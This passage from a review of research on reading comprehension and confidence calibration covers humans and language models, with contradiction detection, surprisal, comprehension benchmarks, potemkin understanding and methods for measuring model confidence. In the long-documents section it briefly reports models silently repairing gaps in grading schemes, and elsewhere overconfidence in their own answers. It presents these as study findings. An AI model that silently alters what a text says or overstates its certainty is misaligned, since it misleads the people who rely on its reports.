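Reviews of these experiments put the average correlation between 0.24 and 0.27, on a scale from −1 to 1, and some experiments have found values close to zero. *Mind the Gap Between Comprehension and Metacomprehension* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), a later meta-analysis, also describes learners as strikingly poor at monitoring their comprehension of texts. Gamma, a commonly used correlation coefficient, is the share of pairs of texts that the reader ranked correctly minus the share she ranked in the wrong order, counting only pairs for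 which both the predictions and the scores differ. A gamma of 0.24 means that she ranked 62% of these pairs correctly, when guessing would have given 50%.

People judge their memory for a list of items much better than their comprehension of a text, probably because they can test themselves on each item as they judge it. Comprehension tests usually ask for inferences that the text doesn't state, and readers can't easily check in advance whether they can draw them. The review *Metacomprehension* argues that the usual experimental method also limits how accurate people can appear, and presents evidence that they reach high accuracy under a different one. The average of 0.24 is therefore better evidence of how well people judge whole texts unaided than of the best they can do.

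*Good Learners Are Poor Monitors*, which combined data from 2,406 people, found that better learners were slightly worse at predicting which items they would remember. The study tested predictions about memory rather than comprehension, but it gives a reason not to assume that a more capable language model's confidence will be more informative.

### Eye movements and the probability of the next word

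Eye movements show where readers had difficulty without relying, as ratings do, on what readers know about themselves. They also allow a direct comparison with language models through surprisal, which is −log₂ *p* for a word with probability *p* given the words before it. A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of one in a thousand has about 10 bits. According to surprisal theory, the effort of processing a word rises in proportion to its surprisal, so a model's probabilities should predict where people struggle.

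Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, tested this on 368 native speakers of English. Many of their sentences were garden-path sentences, which lead readers into a wrong interpretation: "The suspect showed the file deserves further investigation after the murder trial." Readers tend to assume that the suspect showed someone the file, and have to revise that at "deserves". Adding "that" after "showed" removes the ambiguity, so the difference between the two versions measures how much difficulty the misreading causes.

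Timkey and colleagues based their predictions on 409 sets of surprisal estimates from older and mostly small language models, including GPT-2 and the Pythia family, whose largest member has 12 billion parameters. They first estimated from ordinary sentences how much reading time each bit of surprisal adds, then applied that rate to the garden-path sentences. The results at the word that reveals the mistake were as follows.

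| Extra difficulty caused by the ambiguity | Human readers | Largest model prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the word, when the eyes then move forward | 17 ms | 12 ms |
| How often the eyes move back from the word | 92% more | 8% more |
| Time before getting past the word, when the eyes move back | 313 ms | 29 ms |

Surprisal therefore came close to explaining the first pass over the word when the reader carried on without looking back, but it explained very little of the looking back and rereading. At the following word, the last of these gaps widened to 584 ms observed against 29 ms predicted. Better models are unlikely to close it, since models with more parameters and more training data predicted smaller effects, presumably because they assign higher probability to rare but grammatical continuations.

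A steeper conversion from surprisal to reading time would not explain the slowdown in garden-path sentences either. Timkey and colleagues compared words with a GPT-2 surprisal of 12 to 15 bits in ordinary and garden-path sentences. When readers looked back from the next word, they took an average of 802 ms to get past it in ordinary sentences and 1,840 ms in garden-path sentences. A formula based on surprisal alone could not fit both averages.

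A few months earlier, Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026) had shown in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* that a model's surprisal can be made to fit human reading times much better. They trained GPT-2 further on human reading times for garden-path sentences. Before this training, the smallest version captured 7% to 19% of the human slowdown, depending on the construction. Afterward, it captured 73% to 83% on sentences it had not seen. But the reading times came from a method that shows one word at a time, which cannot separate rereading from other causes of the slowdown. The training also made the model worse at predicting text. Yoshida and colleagues ask what could count against surprisal theory if researchers may adjust the probabilities until they fit.

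For ordinary models, then, a low token probability shows that a word was unexpected, but it is a poor guide to whether the reader has to rethink what came before. A model reading clause 19 might give "sixty" a probability of 0.15, a surprisal of less than 3 bits, because sixty days is a normal notice period. The landlord's unusual surname on page one could be far more surprising and cause no difficulty. But this evidence concerns words that a model reads, while a confidence signal normally uses the words it writes.

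### What carries over to language models

Limits on human memory are the most obvious difference between people and models. A person may have forgotten clause 4 by page seventeen, whereas the model still has it in the context window. But forgetting can't fully explain why people miss contradictions, because Glenberg's students missed them between neighbouring sentences with the full text in front of them. Having both statements available doesn't ensure that a person or a model will compare them. The effect of wording might also carry over to models, because they learn from text that uses the same conventions for old and new information. To test this, researchers could present clause 19 either as "the sixty-day notice period" or as a new requirement about keys, and compare how often the model detects the conflict.

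Rereading is harder to compare with what a language model does. Gruteke Klein, Meiri and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times in Information Seeking*, studied people reading a text for the second time. When the model's context included the first reading, its surprisal fell almost to zero and did not predict how long people spent on each word. The model could nearly copy the text from its context, but people still had to do some processing. A standard model also uses about the same computation on every token it reads, so it has no equivalent of a long pause at a difficult word. Its closest equivalent to rereading is returning to an earlier clause in a reasoning trace.

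Glenberg and colleagues argue that people are confident by default because it saves effort. A model that retrieved only clause 4 would be confident for a different reason, but neither the person nor the model would have compared the contradictory statements, and asking "how sure are you?" may not prompt either to do so.

The designs of the human experiments are also useful. Including texts without contradictions reveals false alarms, and asking about each statement separately can distinguish a reader who didn't take in one of them from a reader who took in both but never compared them. Asking how the two statements fit together would expose a reader who had explained the conflict away. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, cite Otero and Kintsch's work to argue that the search for contradictions should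 be automated because people are bad at it. That work is also a reason to test people and models on the same documents. Glenberg's students missed 35% of the contradictions they were looking for, but few people would conclude that the students had understood nothing of the texts.

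## Tests of whether models understand what they read

Glenberg and colleagues could tell that their students were overconfident because they knew which students had found the contradiction. A test of a language model's confidence also needs a separate measure of whether the model understood the text. The usual measure is a set of questions with known answers, but a model can often answer such questions without reading the text. Thirty days is a common notice period for tenants, so a model may give that answer without having seen the lease. That guess would not be evidence of understanding under any definition of the word.

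### Separating reading from prior knowledge

Researchers have four main ways to keep prior knowledge out of the score. Each leaves some other route to a right answer.

| Design | What it rules out | What can still produce a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| A text written after the model's training | Memory of the text or of published answers | General knowledge of the subject |
| The same questions with the passage removed | Questions the model can answer without reading | Superficial clues in the passage |
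| Invented facts | Knowledge of the world | Copying the sentence that best matches the question |
| A text that contradicts what the model learned | Falling back on what the model already believed | Copying, again |

Tests need new texts because benchmarks end up in training data. *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* (Ananya) reports that OpenAI acknowledged training GPT-4 on parts of DROP, a test of reading comprehension. A new test can leak into the next model's training data too. To get around this, *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2026) generates documents from a set of simulated facts. The tester then knows every answer in advance and can produce fresh documents for each new model.

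Removing the passage shows which questions test reading. In *SCOP*, Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2025) put 37,023 questions from existing datasets to GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B without the passages. They kept a question only if both models got it wrong, which left 3,196. The models may have guessed some of the other 91% correctly without knowing the answers. When the answer was a phrase from the text, Xiao and colleagues turned the question and its answer into a yes-or-no question, and kept it only if both models said no. Two models guessing at random would eliminate three-quarters of such questions.

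Invented facts make associations between words less useful. Ananya gives the example of a storm in which a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to "get it repaired". A model can work out that "it" means the roof because texts mention repairing roofs far more often than repairing trees. In 2021, researchers altered such sentences until they made no sense and gave them to RoBERTa, an early language model. It still chose the expected answer at least 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Tests that change a familiar rule have a similar purpose. GPT-4 was much better at adding 27 and 62 in ordinary arithmetic than in base 9, where the answer is 100.

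The last design gives the model a text that contradicts what it learned. *HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) uses 920 items built from 81 health questions, such as whether coffee can help people lose weight. Each item has an answer backed by scientific evidence, a web document that agrees with the answer and another that contradicts it. The documents average 2,347 words. Models answered yes or no without a document, with each document alone, and with both. They were instructed to base the answer on any document provided.

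| Model | Accuracy with no document | With the correct document | With the incorrect document | Agreement with the document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 97.5% | 64.5% | 66.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 80.2% | 95.5% | 42.3% | 76.6% |
| Meditron3-8B (medical) | 82.4% | 91.1% | 60.8% | 65.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.9% | 70.0% | 37.8% | 66.1% |

The scores in the first column are less impressive than they look, since the right answer is "no" for 73.5% of the items. Zhang and colleagues also measured accuracy against the medical evidence when the document was incorrect, so a model that followed the instruction and reported what that document claimed would score zero. They treat a high score here as resistance to misinformation, which is what a patient would want, but it indicates worse reading because the model's answers didn't match the document.

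The last column uses their figures to measure reading, by averaging how often each model's answer matched the document it was given. A faithful reader would get 100%, and a reader who ignored the documents would get 50%. On this measure GPT-4o, the most accurate model with a document, does no better than Llama-3.1-8B. But GPT-4o may have understood the incorrect documents and disbelieved them. The test can't distinguish misreading from disbelief, because the models are asked only whether coffee helps people lose weight. Also asking what the document claims about coffee would separate the two.

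Confidence is ambiguous in the same way. When asked whether cell phones can cause cancer, Meditron3-8B gave the right answer, "no", a probability of 0.74 without a document, 0.96 with the correct document and 0.59 with the incorrect one. The probability depends on both the document's claim and the model's initial confidence in the answer, so the drop to 0.59 does not mean the model had difficulty interpreting the document.

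### The dispute over short texts

Researchers can also exclude prior knowledge by writing about people the model knows nothing about. Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2024) did this with 40 short items in *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*. One item was "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary," followed by a question about whether Mary deceived Lucy. They asked seven models and 400 people each question several times, collecting 26,680 responses. People were right about 90% of the time. The models performed at chance and often changed their answers when asked again. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models did not understand language as people do, perhaps because they lack an operation that combines grammar and meaning.

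Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026) replied in *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements* that the study had overestimated people and underestimated models. Their argument about models is stronger than their argument about people.

Rakshit and colleagues gave the items to 120 people. Half could see the statements while answering and were right 85.2% of the time. The other half saw the question only after the statements had disappeared and were right 73.0% of the time, less often than GPT-4 and Falcon-180B in the original study. Rakshit and colleagues consider the second condition the fairer comparison, because people normally take in language once, in order, and because models' predictions correlate with human reading times in experiments that show one word at a time.

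This argument is weak for reading documents, because a tenant can turn back to clause 4 of a lease and the model has the whole lease in its context window. Timkey and colleagues also found that looking back is the part of human reading that models' predictions explain least. When people could see the text, they outperformed every model that Dentella and colleagues had tested, and Rakshit and colleagues agree.

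Their explanation doesn't account for the remaining gap between 85.2% and 90% either. They point out that the original study counted two very easy attention checks, which made up 5% of the questions. But perfect scores on those would raise 85.2% to only 85.9%. The two groups of participants probably differed in some other way.

The argument that the study underestimated the models is stronger, because some of the original scoring was wrong. For example, the researchers marked Falcon-180B incorrect for answering that Andrew was laughed at by Molly, which the text states. Rakshit and colleagues had 350 people judge the models' 840 longer replies, and counted an error in the original scoring only when at least 80% of the judges disagreed with it. By that standard, 191 replies marked wrong were right and 54 marked right were wrong, a net gain of 16 percentage points for the models. However, people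 in the original study gave only one-word answers, so the correction does not affect the direct comparison with them.

The items are also debatable. Two-fifths of them involve actions that people usually return, such as kissing, hugging and greeting. If Mary hugged Molly, the expected answer to "did Molly hug Mary?" would be "no", although the text is consistent with either answer. People and the two weakest models made more errors on these items.

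In their reply, Rakshit and colleagues compared the probabilities that Llama-2-70B, one of the original seven models, gave to the right and wrong answers. The right answer had the higher probability on every item, even though the model's written answers had been poor. The model was also less certain about kissing, hugging and greeting, where people struggled. Its token probabilities therefore contained information about the text that its written answers did not show.

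In December 2025, Rakshit and colleagues gave the comprehension items to two later reasoning models, o1-mini and GPT-5, and both got everything right. This makes it hard to argue that language models in general lack what the test requires. But the items had been public since 2024, so GPT-5 could have seen them in training. Rakshit and colleagues wrote new sentences for a separate grammar test to avoid this problem, but reused the original comprehension items.

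English is not the best language for testing models. In *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages*, Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026) adapted the items into eleven more languages. The team, which includes two of Dentella's co-authors, tested 40 native speakers of each language and ran three models 40 times in each. Here are the estimated accuracies for five of the languages.

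| Language | People | GPT-4o | Grok-3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 95% | 94% | 92% | 91% |
| Italian | 94% | 89% | 91% | 93% |
| English | 94% | 82% | 91% | 75% |
| Greek | 94% | 72% | 66% | 63% |
| Japanese | 98% | 59% | 59% | 51% |

In 36 comparisons, only GPT-4o in Spanish and DeepSeek-V3 in Italian matched people. The disadvantage for Greek and Japanese is too large to blame on a few disputed items, since people found the same items easy. The study is weaker evidence of how well current models can do, because Moskvina and colleagues told the models to answer in one word, which left no room for written reasoning, and tested no model released after GPT-5. They also marked "unclear" and "impossible to answer" as wrong, which penalizes caution when the text leaves the question open.

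The researchers asked each question three times, so their results also show how well consistency between answers tracks comprehension. In Japanese, DeepSeek-V3 was no more accurate than a coin toss, yet it was more consistent than people. Grok-3 was more consistent than people in nine of the twelve languages but less accurate in all twelve. Someone who treated consistency as a sign of confidence would have trusted both models' misreadings.

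### Right answers by the wrong route

Items about strangers called Mary and Lucy prevent a model from guessing based on what usually happens, but they don't show how much it relies on such guesses when a text allows them. Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2026), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, measured this with CenterBench, a dataset of 9,720 questions about sentences with nested clauses. A simple example is "The cat that the dog chased meowed". A reader can work out who chased whom from the grammar, or assume it from knowing about dogs and cats.

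Madhusudan and colleagues tested six models on pairs of sentences with identical grammar, one plausible and one implausible. In an implausible sentence, for example, mailmen prescribe medicine and doctors deliver mail. A model that relied on grammar alone would do equally well on both. All six did better on the plausible sentences, and the gap grew as the nesting deepened, reaching a median of 26.8 percentage points. In people, the effect of plausibility varied and did not grow steadily with complexity. Reasoning models were more accurate, but their traces still contained guesses based on plausibility, and the models sometimes refused to answer.

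The models seem to rely on plausibility when the grammar gets difficult. That would usually help with an ordinary lease, where most clauses mean what a reader would expect. But it would mislead them about an unusual clause in a complicated sentence, which is often the clause the tenant most needs to know about. Plausibility even hurt the models' performance on one kind of CenterBench question, which asked what action resulted from the events described.

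SCOP tests whether models reach right answers for the wrong reasons in longer passages, by asking the model to identify the sentences that support its answer. One passage says that Thomas Nabbes wrote the play *Hannibal and Scipio* and, several sentences later, that Thomas was educated at Exeter College. The question is where the author of the play was educated. A careful reader needs both sentences, but only one sentence in the passage mentions anyone's education, so a model could answer "Exeter College" without finding out who wrote the play.

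Xiao and colleagues counted how often a model gave the right answer with the wrong supporting sentences.

| Model | Questions that need one sentence | Questions that need several |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.3% | 18.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.8% | 12.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.5% | 19.7% |
| Qwen2-72B | 4.3% | 22.5% |

The four models identified the right evidence 94% of the time when one sentence was enough, but only 37% of the time when the question needed several. When GPT-4o chose the wrong set of sentences, it still answered correctly in about 28% of cases.

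Some of these cases may not be misreadings. Xiao and colleagues required an exact match, so a list with one harmless extra sentence counted as wrong. When they had three people check a sample of the items, all three agreed that an item was valid only 81% of the time, and flaws in the other 19% could explain many of the mismatches. A model's list of supporting sentences, like a reasoning trace, may also not reflect how it reached the answer. Still, bad items alone are unlikely to explain the large gap between the two columns. Supplying the right sentences improved all four models' answers, which suggests that failing to find the evidence was an obstacle.

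### Long documents

Reading a report involves finer judgements than finding an answer in it. A claim can follow from a report that never states it, or be correct except for one detail. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports* (Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tests such judgements with a benchmark built at the research organization RAND. The language models read RAND reports and sorted claims about them into six categories of truthfulness, choosing the right one 48% to 54% of the time.

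RAND's summary doesn't name the systems. Pascal's Chatbot Q&As' *The Mirage of Grounded AI*, a commentary on the full report written by ChatGPT-5.5, identifies them as three ways of giving a model access to the documents:

- Standard retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program selects passages for the model to read, scored 48%.
- GraphRAG, which also organizes the documents' contents as a network of linked items, scored 54%.
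- A long-context system, which puts the text itself into the context window, scored 53%.

The commentary does not name the language models behind them either, so the scores can't be compared with those of any particular model. It lists the six categories as explicitly true, true by inference, partially true, subject to divergent positions, contradicted and unsupported. In one example, a claim described several effects of stress on teachers as statistically significant, but one of them, difficulty coping, was not. The expert marked the claim partially true, whereas GraphRAG marked it true.

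According to the same commentary, accuracy rose to between 75% and 80% when the researchers reduced the six categories to two. Guessing also gets easier with fewer options. If the categories were equally common, guessing would score 17% with six and 50% with two. On that assumption, the systems covered 38% to 45% of the distance from guessing to a perfect score with six categories, and 50% to 60% with two. The systems seem to have grasped the gist better than the nuances, though the gap is smaller than the raw scores suggest.

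The differences between the three systems are probably not meaningful. The benchmark has 240 claims from 14 reports, which gives each score a margin of error of about six points either way. The researchers also relied on individual experts' ratings and did not measure how often two experts would choose the same category. Experts could reasonably disagree about whether a claim is stated or implied, in which case even a perfect reader would score below 100%.

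More recent models do very well on a narrower task. *HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani, last updated August 2026) tests whether models make up evidence when asked for a figure that a long document does not contain. Over 204 questions, Claude Fable 5 scored 100%, GPT-5.5 98.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6%, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 81.4%. Claude Fable 5 ran as an agent, so its score may partly reflect the tools it had. Not inventing a figure is also only one part of comprehension, and a program that always replied "not stated" would score 100% on these questions.

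Context rot is another problem with long documents. Roig tested 33 models on generated documents and found that many could not make good use of as much text as their developers advertised. Roig had invented the facts in the documents, so the models could not rely on prior knowledge, which often helps them with a real report.

*One Scale, Four Texts* (November 2026) shows prior knowledge interfering with reading in current models. It tested them on published grading schemes that have gaps or overlaps. England's scheme, for example, has no R grade for hard exudates, which are fatty deposits in the retina. A model silently repairs the text when it assigns the grade that its prior knowledge suggests the scheme should have given. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 reported such defects, but Claude Haiku 4.5 repaired most of the gaps, even with reasoning on. Reasoning did help Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.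 When the instructions called for a literal reading, reasoning led it to make fewer repairs on 23 of 40 items and more on only one.

When a model repairs a defect in a text, its answer alone does not show whether it noticed the defect. Similarly, readers who explain away a contradiction look the same as readers who missed it.

### Defining a concept and misapplying it

A model may also explain a concept correctly and then misuse it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) names this after Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them. In the paper's main example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't follow it, and then recognized that they didn't rhyme.

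Their argument offers one reason why an exam score, such as GPT-4's on the bar exam, can mean less for a model than for a person. An exam samples only a few of the possible questions about a concept, but it works for people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Suppose *f* is a person's interpretation of a concept, a rule that classifies every possible example as valid or invalid, and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. A keystone is a minimal set of questions *S* such that, for any interpretation a human might have,

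if *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*.

Someone who passes the keystone must therefore have the concept right. A model has potemkin understanding if it passes the keystone but its interpretation differs from *f*\*.

To measure this, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, then tested whether the models could apply them. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, the "potemkin rate", a measure of failure to apply the concept, was 0.55 for judging whether examples fit the concept, 0.40 for producing an example and 0.40 for editing one.

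The first of these rates is double the share of examples the models misjudged, which was about 27.5%. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled it so that 1 would equal chance, since guessing would get half of the yes-or-no judgements right. A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that the doubling inflates the numbers, but it mistakenly halves all three rates. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled only the first, so the models did get 40% of the production and editing tasks wrong.

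The post's better objection is that people also memorize definitions they can't apply, as students often do to pass exams. Mancoridis and colleagues did not give the same tasks to people, so they have not shown that a correct definition is a keystone for humans, and the claim that no human would make the models' combination of errors rests on selected examples. Some of the material was also doubtful. The examples of psychological biases came from 40 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and the experts who labelled them had to use a good deal of judgement. The experiment does show that these models' definitions were a poor guide to their use of the concepts, whether or not the same is true of people.

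Mancoridis and colleagues also asked models to produce an example or non-example of a concept, and later to classify it. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases, once the doubling is undone. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did so in only 2%, yet it misjudged about 24% of the examples that the researchers supplied and got 52% of the editing tasks wrong. Self-contradiction is a sign that something is wrong, but a model that rarely contradicts itself can still misapply concepts, so consistency is weak evidence of understanding.

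All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, but later work still finds gaps of this kind. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (October 2026) tested models on short stories, comparing how well they recognized what a character knows or believes with how well they used it to predict or judge the character's behaviour. The gap ranged from 21.0 to 71.9 percentage points. It was largest for a Llama model that recognized the character's state of mind 99.4% of the time but answered only 27.5% of the questions about behaviour correctly. Help such as a prompt to reason step by step closed part of the gap, so the models had some of the ability but did not use it unprompted.

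*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) reports a related gap in mathematics. Reasoning models that could solve problems often approved flawed reasoning when it ended in a valid answer, especially if steps were missing or in the wrong order. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 did better, which suggests that developers may already have found ways to narrow the gap.

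## Experiments on how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy

A misreading does less harm if the model's confidence falls along with its accuracy, because people then know which answers to check. Researchers have tested many times whether confidence matches accuracy, but mostly with trivia and exam questions that come with no text to read. Those experiments show how well confidence tracks what a model remembers. Far fewer experiments test whether confidence also tracks how well a model has read a document it is given, such as a lease.

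### Six ways to get a confidence score

The network calculates a probability for every token it writes, so the simplest score just combines them. Suppose a model answers a question about the lease in ten tokens, giving "thirty" a probability of 0.80 and each of the other nine 0.99. Multiplying all ten gives 0.73, the probability of that exact answer. Products shrink as answers get longer, however, so researchers often use the geometric mean,

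confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n),

as *Intrinsic Sequence-Likelihood Confidence in Retrieval-Dominated Extractive QA* (2026) does. Here the mean is 0.97. It no longer penalizes length, but the nine easy tokens now almost hide the only one that is likely to be wrong. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, point out that this averaging has little theoretical justification, although it has worked well in practice.

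Another way to measure a model's confidence is to ask the model for it. A typical prompt, from *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), instructs the model to answer in at most one sentence and add a confidence score between 0 and 100. Any chatbot can state its confidence this way, even if its developer doesn't release token probabilities.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had models judge their own answers. The model first answered a question. In a second prompt, the researchers repeated the question with the proposed answer and asked whether that answer was (A) true or (B) false. The score, called P(True), is the probability the model assigned to "(A)". In one version, the second prompt also listed several other answers the model had given to the same question. In the lease example, the model might see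 both "thirty days" and "sixty days" before judging either.

Sampling agreement measures confidence without asking the model to judge it. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a version in which researchers ask the same question twenty times with some randomness and use the share of the most common answer as the confidence score. If 14 of the 20 answers are "thirty days", confidence is 0.70. Steyvers and Peters note a similar theory of human confidence, in which people feel sure when the candidate answers that occur to them agree. The weakness of simple counting is that it can treat "30 days" and "thirty days" as different answers.

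Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced, removes that problem by grouping answers by meaning. They sampled ten answers to each question. A second, smaller model then checked pairs of answers and put two in the same group if, given the question, each implied the other. Adding up the probabilities within each group *c* gives p(*c*), and the semantic entropy is

SE = −Σ p(*c*) ln p(*c*).

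Suppose a model, when asked for the capital of France, gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "Rome" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. Those are three different meanings, and the entropy is 0.94. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", an entropy calculated over exact wordings is still 0.94. But there are now only two meanings, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, so

SE = −(0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 0.33.

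A value of 0 means that every sample had the same meaning. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes uncertainty about the question from confidence in one answer. This measure captures uncertainty about the question, so the 0.33 is the same whether the model's final answer is "Paris" or "London".

Finally, researchers can train a model to predict its own accuracy. Kadavath and colleagues had a model answer each trivia question 30 times, then added an output to the model and trained it to predict the share of those answers that were right. The trained model makes this prediction, which they called P(IK), for "I know", before proposing any answer.

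The choice of method matters a good deal. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) compared several methods on PopQA, a set of factual questions, and averaged the results separately for ordinary instruction-following models and for reasoning models.

| Method | ECE, instruction models | AUC, instruction models | ECE, reasoning models | AUC, reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.88 |
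| P(True) | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| Trained prediction, P(IK) | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.86 |
| Stated confidence | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.68 |

Stated confidence did worst on both calibration and ranking. Token probabilities ranked the answers well but were badly calibrated. The trained prediction was well calibrated but ranked the answers no better than token probabilities did.

### The first results and what changed

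Kadavath and colleagues tested models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, as long as it could see the options and only had to answer with a letter. This format helps because the model doesn't have to divide its probability among different phrasings of one answer. When the researchers replaced an option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, and even the largest model was biased against choosing it. P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being correct, depended heavily on the prompt. Without worked examples, scores were typically close to 50% and poorly calibrated. With twenty examples, calibration was reasonable, and answers that scored above 50% were much more likely to be right than answers in general.

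These models were plain text predictors, unlike today's chatbots. Kadavath and colleagues also tested a version trained on human feedback, and its probabilities were badly calibrated. Flattening them all by the same amount largely fixed the problem on three tests, but the researchers warned that this simple correction might not be enough after more intensive reinforcement learning. Reasoning models now get much more reinforcement learning, so the good calibration found in 2022 is weak evidence that they are well calibrated too.

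Chat formats label each turn with its speaker, whereas the text given to the 2022 models didn't explicitly mark which words were the model's own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared a model's confidence in the same answer when it was labeled as the model's own or as the user's, and found overconfidence in the answers labeled as the model's own. A tenant who wants a second opinion on a summary might therefore do better to paste it into a new conversation than to ask "are you sure?" in the old one.

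Semantic entropy was also first tested on models that are now old. Kuhn and colleagues used OPT, a family of open models with up to 30 billion parameters, and reached an AUC of 0.83 on trivia questions. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 30 combinations of models and question sets and found an average AUC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for entropy that ignored meaning. P(True) seemed to improve as models got larger, so its disadvantage may have shrunk since.

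The method detects variation between a model's answers. Farquhar and colleagues designed it to catch confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. A model that has learned a misconception may give the same wrong answer every time, in which case the entropy is zero. The entropy is also zero if a model retrieves only clause 4 of the lease and answers "thirty days" all ten times. The method can also raise false alarms when it groups answers incorrectly. In one published example, it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different meanings and wrongly flagged the answer.

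Kuhn and colleagues measured only discrimination, because calibration would have required adding up the probability of every possible way to phrase the right answer. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) avoids this calculation by using the share of samples in each meaning group as the confidence. ECE can then be measured for free-form answers without access to token probabilities.

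### Whether confidence reflects a model's own ability

A model's confidence can be useful even if the model has no knowledge of itself. It can recognize that a question is obscure and report low confidence because obscure questions are hard for every model. Kadavath and colleagues tried to separate self-knowledge from this general sense of difficulty, using two 12-billion-parameter models that were trained on different text and then trained to predict their own accuracy. The models showed a little self-knowledge. Each model's P(IK), its predicted probability of answering correctly, averaged 0.46 to 0.48 on questions that only it answered correctly and about 0.41 on questions that only the other model answered correctly.

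Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, looked for it in 20 models without any such training. The models ranged from Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each item in six benchmarks, they asked the model whether it could answer correctly without some form of help, and required a yes or no. On five of the benchmarks, they also asked in retrospect whether the model, given that it had succeeded with the help, could have succeeded without it. The two versions had much the same overall structure.

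For each benchmark, they then asked one typical model the yes-or-no question 20 times and used its share of yeses to predict whether it would answer correctly. For comparison, they made the same prediction by averaging one answer from each model.

| Benchmark | What the model saw | What it had to do without | Typical model | AUC from its own answers | AUC from all models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
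| SQuAD | Question | Wikipedia passage | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 |
| MMLU-Pro | Exam question | Answer options | GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 |
| LegalBench | Question and contract excerpt | Formal definition | Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 |
| MATH | Competition problem | Worked solution | GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad problem | Worked solution | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 |
| SciCode | Programming task | Background facts | Llama 3.1-70B | 0.590 | 0.657 |

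SQuAD normally tests reading comprehension, with answers that are phrases from a given passage. Moran and Whiting removed the passages, so their version tests recall of facts. Its results are therefore not evidence about how well a model's confidence tracks its reading comprehension. Some of the questions may also make little sense without their passages.

In five of the six rows, other models' confidence predicted a model's success better than its own did, and in the sixth the two were nearly tied. This seems to be because the models largely agree on which questions are hard and differ mainly in how easy a question must be before they say yes. When two such models disagree, the yes nearly always comes from the one that is generally more confident. Moran and Whiting used a form of factor analysis that estimates the hidden scale behind yes-or-no answers, and found that a single shared factor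 accounted for 55% of the variation in confidence on SQuAD and 48% on MMLU-Pro. Models that were more confident on one benchmark were also more confident on others, and the Gemini models were consistently the most overconfident. The mathematics and programming results had a more complicated structure and violated an assumption of the method, so Moran and Whiting treat those factors as exploratory.

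To test for self-knowledge directly, they compared models in pairs, checking whether a model that predicted it could answer a question did better on that question than a model that predicted it couldn't. The correlation, measured by Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1, averaged 0.037 on SQuAD and 0.025 on Omni-MATH. On every benchmark except MATH, even this small association disappeared among pairs with similar overall accuracy. Such an association can arise without any self-knowledge. For example, pairing a good model with one that can answer nothing and always predicts failure could produce a strong association.

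As a check, Moran and Whiting shuffled the questions separately for each model, keeping each answer with its confidence. This breaks any link between what one model finds hard and what another does. Except on MATH, the pairwise correlation was much higher after shuffling than before. So the models' confidence tracks their accuracy, but mostly through difficulties they share. They conclude that Claude's confidence predicts Gemini's results about as well as it predicts Claude's own.

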